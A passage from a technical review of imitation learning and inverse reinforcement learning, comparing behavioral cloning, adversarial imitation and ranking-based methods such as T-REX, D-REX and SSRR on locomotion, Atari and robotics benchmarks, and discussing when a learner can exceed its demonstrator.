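| Task | BC | GAIL | OPT-AIL | Model-based method | Demonstrator |
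|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 3,609 |
| Walker2d | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 4,637 |
| Humanoid | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 5,885 |

On Hopper, BC reached 79% of the demonstrator's return and the model-based method reached 96%. On Humanoid, BC reached 6% and the model-based method reached 99%. GAIL reached only 27% on Humanoid, whereas Ho and Ermon's GAIL had matched its demonstrator with 80 thinned recordings and a great deal of practice. The two versions of Humanoid also differ, with 376 inputs in the older one and 45 in the newer. The result on this task seems to depend on the particular adversarial method and its training at least as much as on the choice between IRL and BC.

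The BC baseline may also have been weaker than necessary, because its network had two layers of only 256 units. When Li and colleagues reduced their own policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256, its return fell from 4,170 to 705, apparently on Walker2d. BC scored much higher, 2,697, with layers of the same size. Orsini and colleagues found in a much larger study that policy network size made little difference, so the drop may be specific to one implementation. Still, a fair test would have given BC the larger network.

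A small experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating the effects of the reward and of practice. On a 9-by-9 grid, 35% of moves went in an unintended direction, and each learner had one demonstration. BC copied the recorded actions and moved at random in any square it hadn't seen. The IRL learner practiced with a reward of 1 for actions that appeared in the recording. It did about as well as BC when the reward could differ from square to square, but came close to the best possible return when all squares in a 4-by-4 block had to share a reward, which left only nine regions.

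Practice alone helped little here, and restricting the reward made the difference, as the bounds in the previous section suggest. The restriction suited the task, though, because the true rewards all lay in one corner. In locomotion, a neural network's tendency to treat similar states alike may play the same role as the blocks, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Tuning and human demonstrators

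Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which of over 50 design choices matter in adversarial imitation. They used ten tasks with 11 thinned demonstrations each. Good settings gave excellent results on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but were hard to predict. For example, rescaling the inputs to a standard range could help or hurt a lot depending on the task, and often had a larger effect than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Without explicit regularization, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

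Their main performance figures are roughly what someone could expect from trying 13 random configurations. They also ranked the configurations by true return, which is unavailable in a real imitation problem. For BC, at least, prediction error on held-out recordings is a natural substitute, although a low error doesn't guarantee a high return.

Some of GAIL's success may not come from imitation. The bias towards long episodes that kept the delivery robot away from its charger helps on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. These tasks end the episode when the robot falls, so the bias encourages the learner to stay upright, and BC gets no comparable help. On tasks where longer episodes go with better behavior, Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's form of reward did much better than the alternatives, but its advantage disappeared when they corrected for episode length.

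Almost all of these results also depend on artificial demonstrators. Orsini and colleagues had human recordings of two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand. People pause to think, may choose differently in the same situation, and take varying amounts of time. On the human recordings, adversarial imitation worked better with stronger regularization, a different reward formula and a discriminator that ignored the actions. They conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. But they compared versions of adversarial imitation with one another, so it remains unclear whether IRL keeps its advantage over BC with human demonstrators.

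### The cost in practice and computation

Ho and Ermon's GAIL used 25 million environment steps on each of HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, and 75 million on Humanoid. A physical robot taking 20 steps per second would need about two weeks of nonstop practice to complete 25 million steps. On HalfCheetah, GAIL with 4 thinned recordings beat BC with 25. The 25 million steps, or about 25,000 episodes, therefore saved at least 21 recordings, which works out to up to 1,200 practice episodes per recording saved.

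Newer methods are far cheaper, largely because they reuse old experience instead of discarding it after each update. Li and colleagues report that their method needed about 60,000 steps on Hopper, 120,000 on Walker2d and 90,000 on Humanoid, compared with 210,000, 320,000 and 220,000 for OPT-AIL. At 20 steps per second, 90,000 steps take 75 minutes. The 60,000 steps on Hopper amount to about 60 full episodes, slightly fewer than the 64 demonstrations. (OPT-AIL's figure for Humanoid flatters it, since it levelled off at about a third of the demonstrator's return.)

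The model-based method replaces some practice with computation. It trains seven dynamics models, a reward and a policy, and generates imagined episodes to learn from, while BC trains a single network. Searching for good settings multiplies the computation further, and an adversarial method normally needs separate practice runs for each configuration tried.

### Starting from a cloned policy

Ho and Ermon suggested in 2016 that adversarial imitation could need less practice in the environment if it started from a policy trained with BC, which needs none. When Orsini and colleagues tried this, the gain was very small in most environments. The policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began, because the networks that guided its first updates still had random weights.

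Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to the starting reward. Their bound on the learner's shortfall contains one term for errors in the starting policy and another for errors in the starting reward, and cloning reduces only the first. Their method, CoPT-AIL, therefore uses the cloned policy as the starting policy and the logarithm of its action probabilities as the starting reward.

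This works because of the formula for soft-optimal policies in the previous section. With the weight on randomness set to 1, and V(s) for the value of a state, a soft-optimal demonstrator satisfies

$$\ln \pi_E(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s),$$

where s′ is the next state. The last two terms are a case of potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the best policy unchanged in the environment where someone makes it. Over an episode, these terms cancel on average except for the value of the starting state, which no policy can influence. The log-probabilities therefore give the same difference in return between any two policies as the true reward does. An accurate clone already contains a usable reward for its own environment.

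Xu and colleagues tested this on eight simulated control tasks, with 10 or 20 demonstrations and three random seeds. Starting from the clone alone was about as slow as starting from scratch, and was unstable on two tasks. Starting with both the clone and its reward made learning faster and steadier. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the best earlier adversarial methods on all eight tasks, and on four it reached near-demonstrator performance in significantly fewer steps. The comparison also included BC and IQ-Learn, which learns a single value function and derives both a policy and a reward from it.

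CoPT-AIL reduces the amount of training IRL needs, but not the number of demonstrations it ultimately needs. In the bound, the effect of a poor start fades as training continues, while the error due to having few demonstrations stays the same.

### When demonstrations are the scarcer resource

IRL is worth the extra training it requires when the learner can practice easily and safely but demonstrations are expensive. A fast, accurate simulator can run millions of steps without wearing out a machine or endangering anyone, while an hour of a surgeon's or test pilot's time costs a lot. IRL is harder to justify for a company that has thousands of hours of recorded driving but no realistic simulator, because more recordings may cost it almost nothing and a bad trial policy could cause a crash.

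It also makes sense to test a carefully trained clone before starting any practice. If the dynamics are nearly deterministic and the task always starts in much the same way, the clone may need only a few complete recordings and some weight decay. A large shortfall like the one on Humanoid is a better reason to try IRL, if it persists with a larger network and stronger regularization.

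## When can inverse reinforcement learning do better than the demonstrator?

The bounds and experiments above mostly treat the demonstrator's return as the target, which is a low target if the demonstrator is mediocre. Most IRL methods don't exceed it, even though they optimize an inferred reward. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) explain in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that imitation methods usually either mimic the demonstrator or find a reward under which the demonstrator appears near-optimal. Optimizing such a reward leaves little room to improve on the demonstrator.

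Feature matching has the same ceiling, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee limits how far the learner can score above the demonstrator as well as below. If the demonstrator earns 40 points out of a possible 100, a learner that matches it to within 1 point earns between 39 and 41. In Ho and Ermon's tests, GAIL scored up to 8% above its demonstrators, but it isn't designed to outperform them.

IRL can remove a demonstrator's random slips, as in the delivery robot example, but so can a clone that always takes its most likely action. Such a clone is therefore a useful benchmark alongside the demonstrator.

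### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, made it possible for the learner to outperform the demonstrator by giving it the sign of each feature's weight. The reward is still a weighted sum of known features, but an engineer defines each feature so that more of it never lowers the reward. All the learner knows about the weights is that none is negative and they sum to one.

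Learning then becomes a game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the demonstrator. Let μ(ψ) be the policy's average feature values and μ_E the demonstrator's. The value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\,\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\big].$$

Suppose the demonstrator averages 0.5 on each of two features, and some available policy averages 0.7 on the first and 0.6 on the second. The policy leads by 0.2 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second. Its overall lead is a weighted average of these two numbers, so it is at least 0.1 whatever the weights are. The learner can adopt this policy without finding out what the demonstrator wants.

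ψ may also be a random mixture of policies, so no single policy has to exceed the demonstrator on every feature. Two policies with feature averages of (0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.9) each fall below the demonstrator on one feature. Choosing between them by coin toss at the start of each episode gives averages of (0.6, 0.65), which again exceed the demonstrator's by at least 0.1 on each feature.

The value v* is never negative, since the learner can always match the demonstrator. It is zero when every gain on one feature requires a loss on another, so the method cannot then correct a demonstrator who makes the wrong trade-off. Suppose the demonstrator achieves (0.7, 0.6) and the only alternative is (0.9, 0.3). If the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the alternative is better, at 0.84 against 0.69. If the weights are reversed, it is much worse, at 0.36 against 0.61, so a learner that guards against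 the worst case will stay with the demonstrator's choice.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. It outputs a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. With high probability, the mixture's return is at least the demonstrator's return plus v* − ε, where ε covers the estimation and planning errors.

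This guarantees an improvement only if v* is larger than ε. In the two-feature example, the bound requires about 7,900 recordings to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95% confidence, even if planning is exact. The number actually needed is probably much lower, but estimation error could easily cancel out a small advantage.

The improvement requires knowing the sign of each feature's reward weight. An engineer who is unsure about a feature can include both it and its negative, but any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. Syed and Schapire show that this forces v* to zero, so the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

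They tested the method in a simulator of a three-lane highway, with features that reward driving fast, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The table compares their method with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
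|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-based method | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game-based method | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game-based method, no demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced the bad driver's crashes, while the game-based method avoided them. But the game-based method drove the same way without a demonstrator, because the features already described good driving, so the bad demonstrations seem to have contributed nothing.

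The demonstrator's speed may even have made the result worse. If only speed matters, a policy that slows down to avoid crashes does worse than this demonstrator, so the learner kept its speed and still crashed every two seconds. The guarantee did not ensure any improvement either, because no policy can exceed the top speed, which makes v* zero.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) reduces the same game to a single choice. A demonstrator takes the better of two actions 90% of the time and earns 0.9α on average, where α is an unknown positive number. A clone that copies these frequencies earns the same. A learner given that α is positive always takes the better action and earns α, although a clone that always took its most likely action would also earn α.

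They also show that the guarantee can fail if the learner doesn't see everything the demonstrator reacts to. In their example, a driver responds correctly to the brake lights of the car in front, but the recordings omit the lights. Every recorded outcome is good, whichever action the driver took, so the learner concludes that its actions don't matter. Any fixed action is right only half the time and earns 0.5α, compared with the driver's α. Practice in the environment would expose this error, but the learner still couldn't match the driver without seeing the lights.

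### Planning without the demonstrator's noise

IRL can also improve on a demonstrator if it has a correct model of the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose a long route gives a reward of 0.5, while a short route leads to a choice between a good exit with a reward of 1 and a bad exit with a reward of −1. The demonstrator chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(0.5 × expected value), and the expected value of the short route accounts for the chance that it will then take the bad exit.

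At the second choice, the demonstrator picks the good exit with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.73.$$

The short route is therefore worth 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 to it, slightly less than the long route. It takes the long route about 50.5% of the time and averages about 0.48.

A clone that copies these probabilities also averages 0.48. If it always takes the most likely action instead, it chooses the long route and gets 0.5. With few recordings, it might choose the short route by chance and get 1, but with more data it would choose the long route. Removing the noise from each action separately doesn't help much, because the demonstrator's first choice already allows for the mistakes it expects to make later.

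IRL with the right model can infer the rewards from the choice frequencies. Let b be the unknown reward at the bad exit. The odds at the second choice are e to 1, so half the difference between the exits' rewards must equal 1, and the good exit pays b + 2. The demonstrator reaches the good exit with probability 0.73 once it takes the short route, so that route is worth b + 2 × 0.73, or b + 1.46, to it. Its nearly even split at the start implies that the long route is worth about 0.04 more, or b + 1.5. Each episode collects exactly one of these rewards, so the value of b doesn't affect their ranking. The good exit beats the long route by 0.5, so a learner that plans without noise heads for the good exit and gets the full reward of 1.

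The choice of model is crucial. The path probabilities are about 50% for the long route, 36% for the good exit and 13% for the bad one. Maximum entropy IRL would therefore infer that the long route has the highest reward, and its planner would get 0.5. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty, because maximum likelihood tends to assign higher rewards to frequent actions even if they are not optimal.

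We can't tell from the recordings alone which model is right, because a demonstrator who really preferred the long route could produce the same frequencies. The strength of the noise matters less in this example, because assuming a factor other than 0.5 would rescale all the inferred differences without changing their order. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating how reliably people choose is particularly harmful to reward inference.

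If the learner models the noise correctly, a noisy demonstrator can be more informative than a perfect one. A perfect demonstrator would always take the short route and the good exit, which reveals the best path but not whether the long route is better than the bad exit. How often the noisy demonstrator makes each choice reveals the differences between all three rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) makes the general point that irrationality can increase the information a policy carries about the reward, provided the learner models it correctly.

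### Knowing how far demonstrators fall short

Kim and colleagues assume a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, instead of modeling the noise. Their method then looks for a reward under which every demonstrator's shortfall stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards, and the true reward stays in the set if the assumed limits are correct.

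One of their guarantees applies when some demonstrator, or an average of several, behaves almost optimally. The other needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's constraint must rule it out. The limits also have to be fairly tight, because a loose limit rules out very few rewards.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the learner to another square. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward, so a lower score is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while a maximum entropy baseline's score only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. The baseline's small improvement makes sense because, even with 20 demonstrators, 19 of them ignored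 any given portal.

In another test, each of five demonstrators knew one of five arithmetic tools. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score sequences of tool calls, then checked whether it scored the optimal sequence higher than one with at most one error. It did so 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy baseline.

These tests show that the method infers better rewards from poor demonstrators, but not that a learner trained on those rewards would beat the demonstrators. The grid score is an imperfect guide, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and would get a perfect 0. Kim and colleagues exclude constant rewards by choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy assumed to be much worse. This assumption and the limits both give the method useful extra information, but in practice users would often have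 to guess or tune the limits.

### How accurate the inferred reward must be

Brown and colleagues give a general condition for beating the demonstrator. Let R* be the true reward, R̂ the inferred reward, and ‖ε‖∞ the largest difference between them in any state. Write J* for the best possible return and J_D for the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. The learned policy is guaranteed to beat that average if

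$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the discount factor and the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features with bounded weights. The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, so there must be enough room for improvement to absorb the learner's errors.

The last term adds up the reward error over an episode. An error of at most ‖ε‖∞ per step can change a discounted return by at most ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the error makes the best policy look that much worse and the learned policy look that much better, which gives the factor of 2.

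The term ε_Φ plays the role of a planning error, but Brown and colleagues define it as the largest difference between the learned policy's feature totals and those of the truly optimal policy. This difference can be large even with perfect planning if the inferred reward is slightly wrong. The proof only requires a bound on how much better the truly optimal policy does than the learned policy under the inferred reward. That gap is never more than the planner's shortfall from the best possible return under the inferred reward, so the condition also holds with this shortfall in place of ε_Φ.

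Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, the best policy earns 9 and the demonstrator earns 6. The inferred reward is off by at most 0.1 in any state, and the planner loses another 0.5. The right side is 0.5 + 0.2/0.1 = 2.5, which is below the demonstrator's shortfall of 3, so the learner is guaranteed to earn at least 6.5.

The table shows what happens if γ increases while the shortfall stays at 3 and the planning error at 0.5.

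| γ | Reward-error term if the error is 0.1 | Largest reward error the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.0125 |
| 0.999 | 200 | 0.00125 |

If the demonstrator loses a fixed number of points, for example through one bad decision, each additional 9 in the discount factor makes the accuracy requirement ten times stricter. If the demonstrator instead loses 0.3 points at every step, its shortfall grows from 3 to 30 to 300, and the allowed reward error stays at or just below 0.15. So a long horizon mainly makes it difficult to guarantee an improvement on demonstrators whose mistakes are rare or isolated.

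The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the learner in the route example sets b to 0, it infers rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 where the true values are 1, 0.5 and −1. Every inferred reward is 1 too high, so the error term is 2, much more than the demonstrator's shortfall of 0.52. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will outperform the demonstrator, but the learner still finds the best path because adding the same amount to every path's reward doesn't change their order.

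It is also hard to apply, because checking it requires knowing the true reward, and the error matters in every state, including states that appear in no recording. Brown and colleagues used the theorem mainly to motivate D-REX, a method that infers rewards from automatically ranked behavior.

### Helicopter aerobatics

In an early physical test, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, 2010) used an expert pilot's demonstrations to teach radio-controlled helicopters weighing about 5 kg to perform flips, rolls, loops and complete airshows. The pilot flew each maneuver about ten times, and the researchers usually kept the best five or so.

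Their algorithm treats each attempt as a noisy recording of a single flight path that the pilot intended. Because the attempts run at different speeds, the algorithm alternates between matching up their corresponding moments and estimating the intended path, using a model of the helicopter's dynamics to keep the path physically plausible. Simply averaging the attempts could produce a path the helicopter cannot fly.

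Like the route example, this approach models the demonstrator's errors and then plans without them. If the errors in five attempts were independent and equally large, averaging would reduce their typical size by a little over half, but it could not remove an error that the pilot made every time. The researchers therefore added a separate term for slow drift in position, along with advice about the maneuvers, such as that a flip should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane.

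The method is only partly IRL, because it infers a target path but the researchers then choose by hand a reward that penalizes departures from it. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked well. A controller then used the dynamics model to plan two seconds ahead, 20 times per second. After each flight, the researchers could improve the model with the new data. On the first airshow, this reduced the typical position error from 3.29 to 1.75 meters.

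*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, an earlier paper from the project, reports that the helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations "in all cases". The 2010 paper is slightly more cautious and says the controllers performed as well as the pilot and often better. Its evidence is a set of plots in which the autonomous flights typically follow the target more consistently than the pilot's, and the pilot's agreement that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

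The pilot's judgment is some evidence, since he knew what he had been trying to do. But the paper gives no numerical score for the pilot, and measuring closeness to the inferred path favors the controller, which was designed to follow that path. The paper does compare the controller numerically with the team's earlier one, which used a target path written by hand. During rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 meters with the new method and 4.6 meters with the old one. The old method also failed repeatedly on the tic-toc, a maneuver in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, while the new method succeeded on its first attempt.

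The helicopter also flew a maneuver called chaos, in which it flips repeatedly while spinning quickly, although the pilot had demonstrated only ordinary flips. For this, the researchers had to redesign the controller to handle the spin separately.

The project is good evidence that a machine can fly better than the demonstrations it learned from, at least in the pilot's judgment. It is weaker evidence about IRL in particular, because the selection of the best attempts, the pilot's advice, the dynamics model and the fast feedback controller could all have contributed, and the researchers did not compare the result with a cloned policy.

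## What extra information lets a learned reward go past the best demonstration?

The methods in the previous section rely on knowledge that can be hard to supply, such as the sign of every feature's weight or a correct model of the demonstrator's noise. A ranking of demonstrations is often easier to get, because people can usually tell which of two attempts went better even if they can't do the task well themselves. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which infers a reward from ranked demonstrations and then optimizes it.

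### How a ranking points past the best demonstration

Suppose the delivery robot's demonstrator recorded two poor episodes. In one, the robot drove straight through both puddles, for a return of −3. In the other, it took the middle row but came down one square too early and crossed one puddle, for a return of 10 − 5 − 5 = 0. A policy cloned from either episode would also drive through at least one puddle.

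Now someone ranks the second episode above the first, without giving any scores. If each move carries a penalty of m and each puddle a penalty of p, the ranking implies that 5m + p < 3m + 2p, so p is greater than 2m. If m is positive, the dry detour's total penalty of 5m is lower than that of either recorded route, so a robot that optimizes this reward finds a route that nobody demonstrated.

This works because the two episodes differ in how many puddles they cross. The ranking provides no information about the charger's value because both episodes reach the charger.

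T-REX replaces the hand-picked features with a neural network that assigns a reward to each state, such as a few frames of a video game. It uses the recorded states but not the actions. Twelve ranked demonstrations yield only 66 pairs, so T-REX compares short snippets of the demonstrations and assumes that the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration is better. This assumption is sometimes wrong, but it provides thousands of training pairs.

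Let R̂(τ) be the sum of the network's rewards over a snippet τ, and let i ≺ j mean that τ_j comes from the better demonstration. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \prec j} \log \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}.$$

The fraction is the predicted probability that τ_j is the better snippet. If τ_j's total is 2 points higher than the other snippet's, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss, and if it is 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13. This step is ordinary supervised learning and needs no environment. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize the finished reward.

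A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, but the ranking in T-REX rules it out. The zero reward gives both snippets in a pair the same total, so the predicted chance that either one is better is 50%, and the loss is 0.69 per pair. Any reward that gives the better snippets higher totals on average can achieve a lower loss, at least after scaling it down.

T-REX compares snippets of equal length, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally and doesn't change the loss. The ranking therefore can't determine whether surviving another step is worth anything. In the Atari experiments, T-REX squeezed each reward into the range from 0 to 1 before optimizing it, so every extra step of survival added reward.

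### T-REX on Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game. The demonstrators were reinforcement learning agents at different early stages of training, and T-REX trained for 50 million frames per game. In one test, they ranked the demonstrations by true score. In another, crowdworkers watched pairs of videos and chose the better one, and the researchers used the most common of six answers for each pair.

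| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Accuracy of crowd's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

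With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. With the crowd's ranking, it beat the best demonstration in five.

These scores are the best of three training runs, chosen by true score. If scores are roughly normally distributed across runs, the best of three averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This hardly matters for Breakout, but it could matter for Seaquest, where the margin is small.

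The locomotion results don't have this problem, because they are averages over five runs. T-REX traveled farther than the best demonstration in seven of eight settings on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. It did so in seven of eight again when the ranking was the order in which a learning agent had produced the episodes. That order takes no extra work to collect, but it is informative only if the demonstrator improved over time.

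T-REX did less well on games with several competing objectives. Trained on recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, it beat the best human score on Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. But it scored 551 to the best human's 1,360 on Ms Pacman, and 0 to 2,600 on Montezuma's Revenge. *SPLASH!* (2025) suggests that sections of a long game are hard to compare, which would also help explain the zero on Hero.

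The comparison with cloning was rather weak because the baseline was a form of BC that isn't given the demonstrator's actions and infers them from changes in the state. It scored below the demonstrations' average in all eight games, whereas ordinary BC came close to the average in most of the games in the researchers' next paper.

### Making a ranking out of noise

In that next paper, Brown and colleagues introduced D-REX, which does not need anyone to rank the demonstrations. It first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone while replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting episodes by noise level, on the assumption that more noise makes an episode worse, and passes them to T-REX. On Atari, a clone trained on ten demonstrations generated 100 episodes for ranking, 20 at each of five noise levels from 2% to 100%.

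A simple calculation supports the assumption. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β, and D-REX replaces a fraction ε of its actions. If there are many possible actions and only one is best, the share of wrong actions is about

$$1 - \beta(1-\varepsilon).$$

With β = 0.6, the mistake rate rises from 40% without noise to 70% at half noise and 100% at full noise. But the calculation counts all mistakes equally, even though one random action at a cliff edge can do more harm than a hundred on open ground.

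D-REX uses the noise to choose a direction to extrapolate in. It rewards features that become rarer as noise increases and penalizes those that become more common. The learned reward then favors behavior that is even less like random behavior than the demonstrator's. This helps if the demonstrator is a half-competent player who differs from a random one through skill, but it could backfire if the difference is a bad habit.

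D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong, again counting the best of three runs. It scored 973 against 188 on HalfCheetah and 2,072 against 1,168 on Hopper. GAIL scored 2,700 on Hopper without a ranking. In the T-REX experiments, GAIL had also beaten the best Hopper demonstration at all three levels of demonstrator skill. GAIL's bias towards long episodes may explain its results on Hopper.

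### How much comes from staying alive

D-REX also scales its Atari rewards to between 0 and 1, so Brown and colleagues checked whether it succeeded merely by rewarding survival. They trained an agent the same way but without demonstrations, giving it a reward of 1 at every step.

| Game | Best demonstration | BC | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
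| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX did better than the plain survival reward in six of the seven games, so its reward must capture more than survival. The clearest cases are Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing. But the survival reward alone beat the best demonstration in three games. It achieved about two-thirds of D-REX's improvement over the best demonstration on Beam Rider and about three-quarters on Q*bert.

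The demonstrations in the T-REX experiments were worse, so survival would have looked even better there. Survival's scores in this table exceed the best T-REX demonstration in five of the seven games the two papers share. On Beam Rider it also outscores T-REX itself, 5,584 to 3,336, which may be why crowdworkers who were right only 63% of the time did no harm on that game. Exceeding a weak demonstrator therefore does not show that a method inferred what the demonstrator was trying to do.

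There is a similar doubt about the Q*bert results. T-REX's policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. Its learned reward didn't track the true score well on this game, so the high score was probably a lucky side effect. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Q*bert, D-REX beat the best demonstration on Atari by 39% on average.

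D-REX also needed help to start playing. In early attempts, the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. D-REX fixed this by adding four recordings per game in which the player does nothing, and ranking them last. This is sensible, but it adds more human knowledge about the task.

### An independent test and a successor

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) compares D-REX with a new method, SSRR, on the paper's own demonstrations. The table shows true returns.

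| Task | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Chen and colleagues independently confirmed that D-REX can beat the best demonstration, which it did on all three tasks. But for both methods, they trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one. Nobody could make that choice in a real problem, where the true reward is unknown, and it may have affected the results a lot. On Hopper, the average correlation between D-REX's rewards and the true reward was −0.02 when the noisy episodes came from a clone, as in standard D-REX, and 0.80 when they came from a policy trained by adversarial IRL.

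SSRR addresses a flaw in D-REX's use of noise levels. Suppose three episodes have noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100%, and let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be their predicted returns. With r₁ and r₃ fixed, the terms of the loss that involve r₂ are

$$\log(1+e^{r_2-r_1}) + \log(1+e^{r_3-r_2}),$$

and they are smallest when r₂ is exactly halfway between the other two. The loss therefore pushes an episode with 1% noise towards the same score as one with 50% noise, because it uses only their order.

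In tests on ten Atari and MuJoCo tasks, Chen and colleagues found that performance usually follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases. SSRR first runs adversarial IRL to get a rough reward and a policy. It adds noise to that policy, scores the resulting episodes with the rough reward, and fits an S-curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward to reproduce the curve. The rough reward can be wrong about individual episodes as long as the overall curve is about right.

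They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. SSRR's successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did, and the ball's downward acceleration, which partly reflects spin, was 14% higher. Ordinary adversarial IRL, trained on the same demonstrations, showed no significant improvement over them on either measure. The test included only ten successful SSRR strokes and left out the quarter of attempts that failed. Still, it suggests that the gain came from the noise step rather than from IRL itself.

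Later papers question whether noise reliably lowers performance. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) points out that the damage depends on whether the noise occurs in critical states, and that random actions produce only some of the ways to do a task badly. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that in more complex domains, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

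### Rewarding novelty

A learner can also go past its demonstrator by looking for situations the demonstrator never reached. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ILDE, which adds together three rewards. The first is an imitation reward from a discriminator, as in GAIL. The second is a curiosity reward, which uses a model trained to predict the next state in the demonstrations. This reward is higher when the model predicts the learner's own steps poorly, so it encourages the learner to depart from the demonstrations. The third is an exploration bonus for states that differ from the learner's other recent states.

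Zhao and colleagues tested ILDE on six Atari games with ten runs each, and removed its parts in turn. The learner received only a tenth of the play up to the demonstrator's first lost life. A score of 1 in the table means the learner matched the demonstrator.

| Rewards used | Average score relative to demonstrator | Games won against demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, curiosity and exploration | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |
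| Curiosity and exploration | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| Curiosity (an earlier method, GIRIL) | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Imitation and exploration | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
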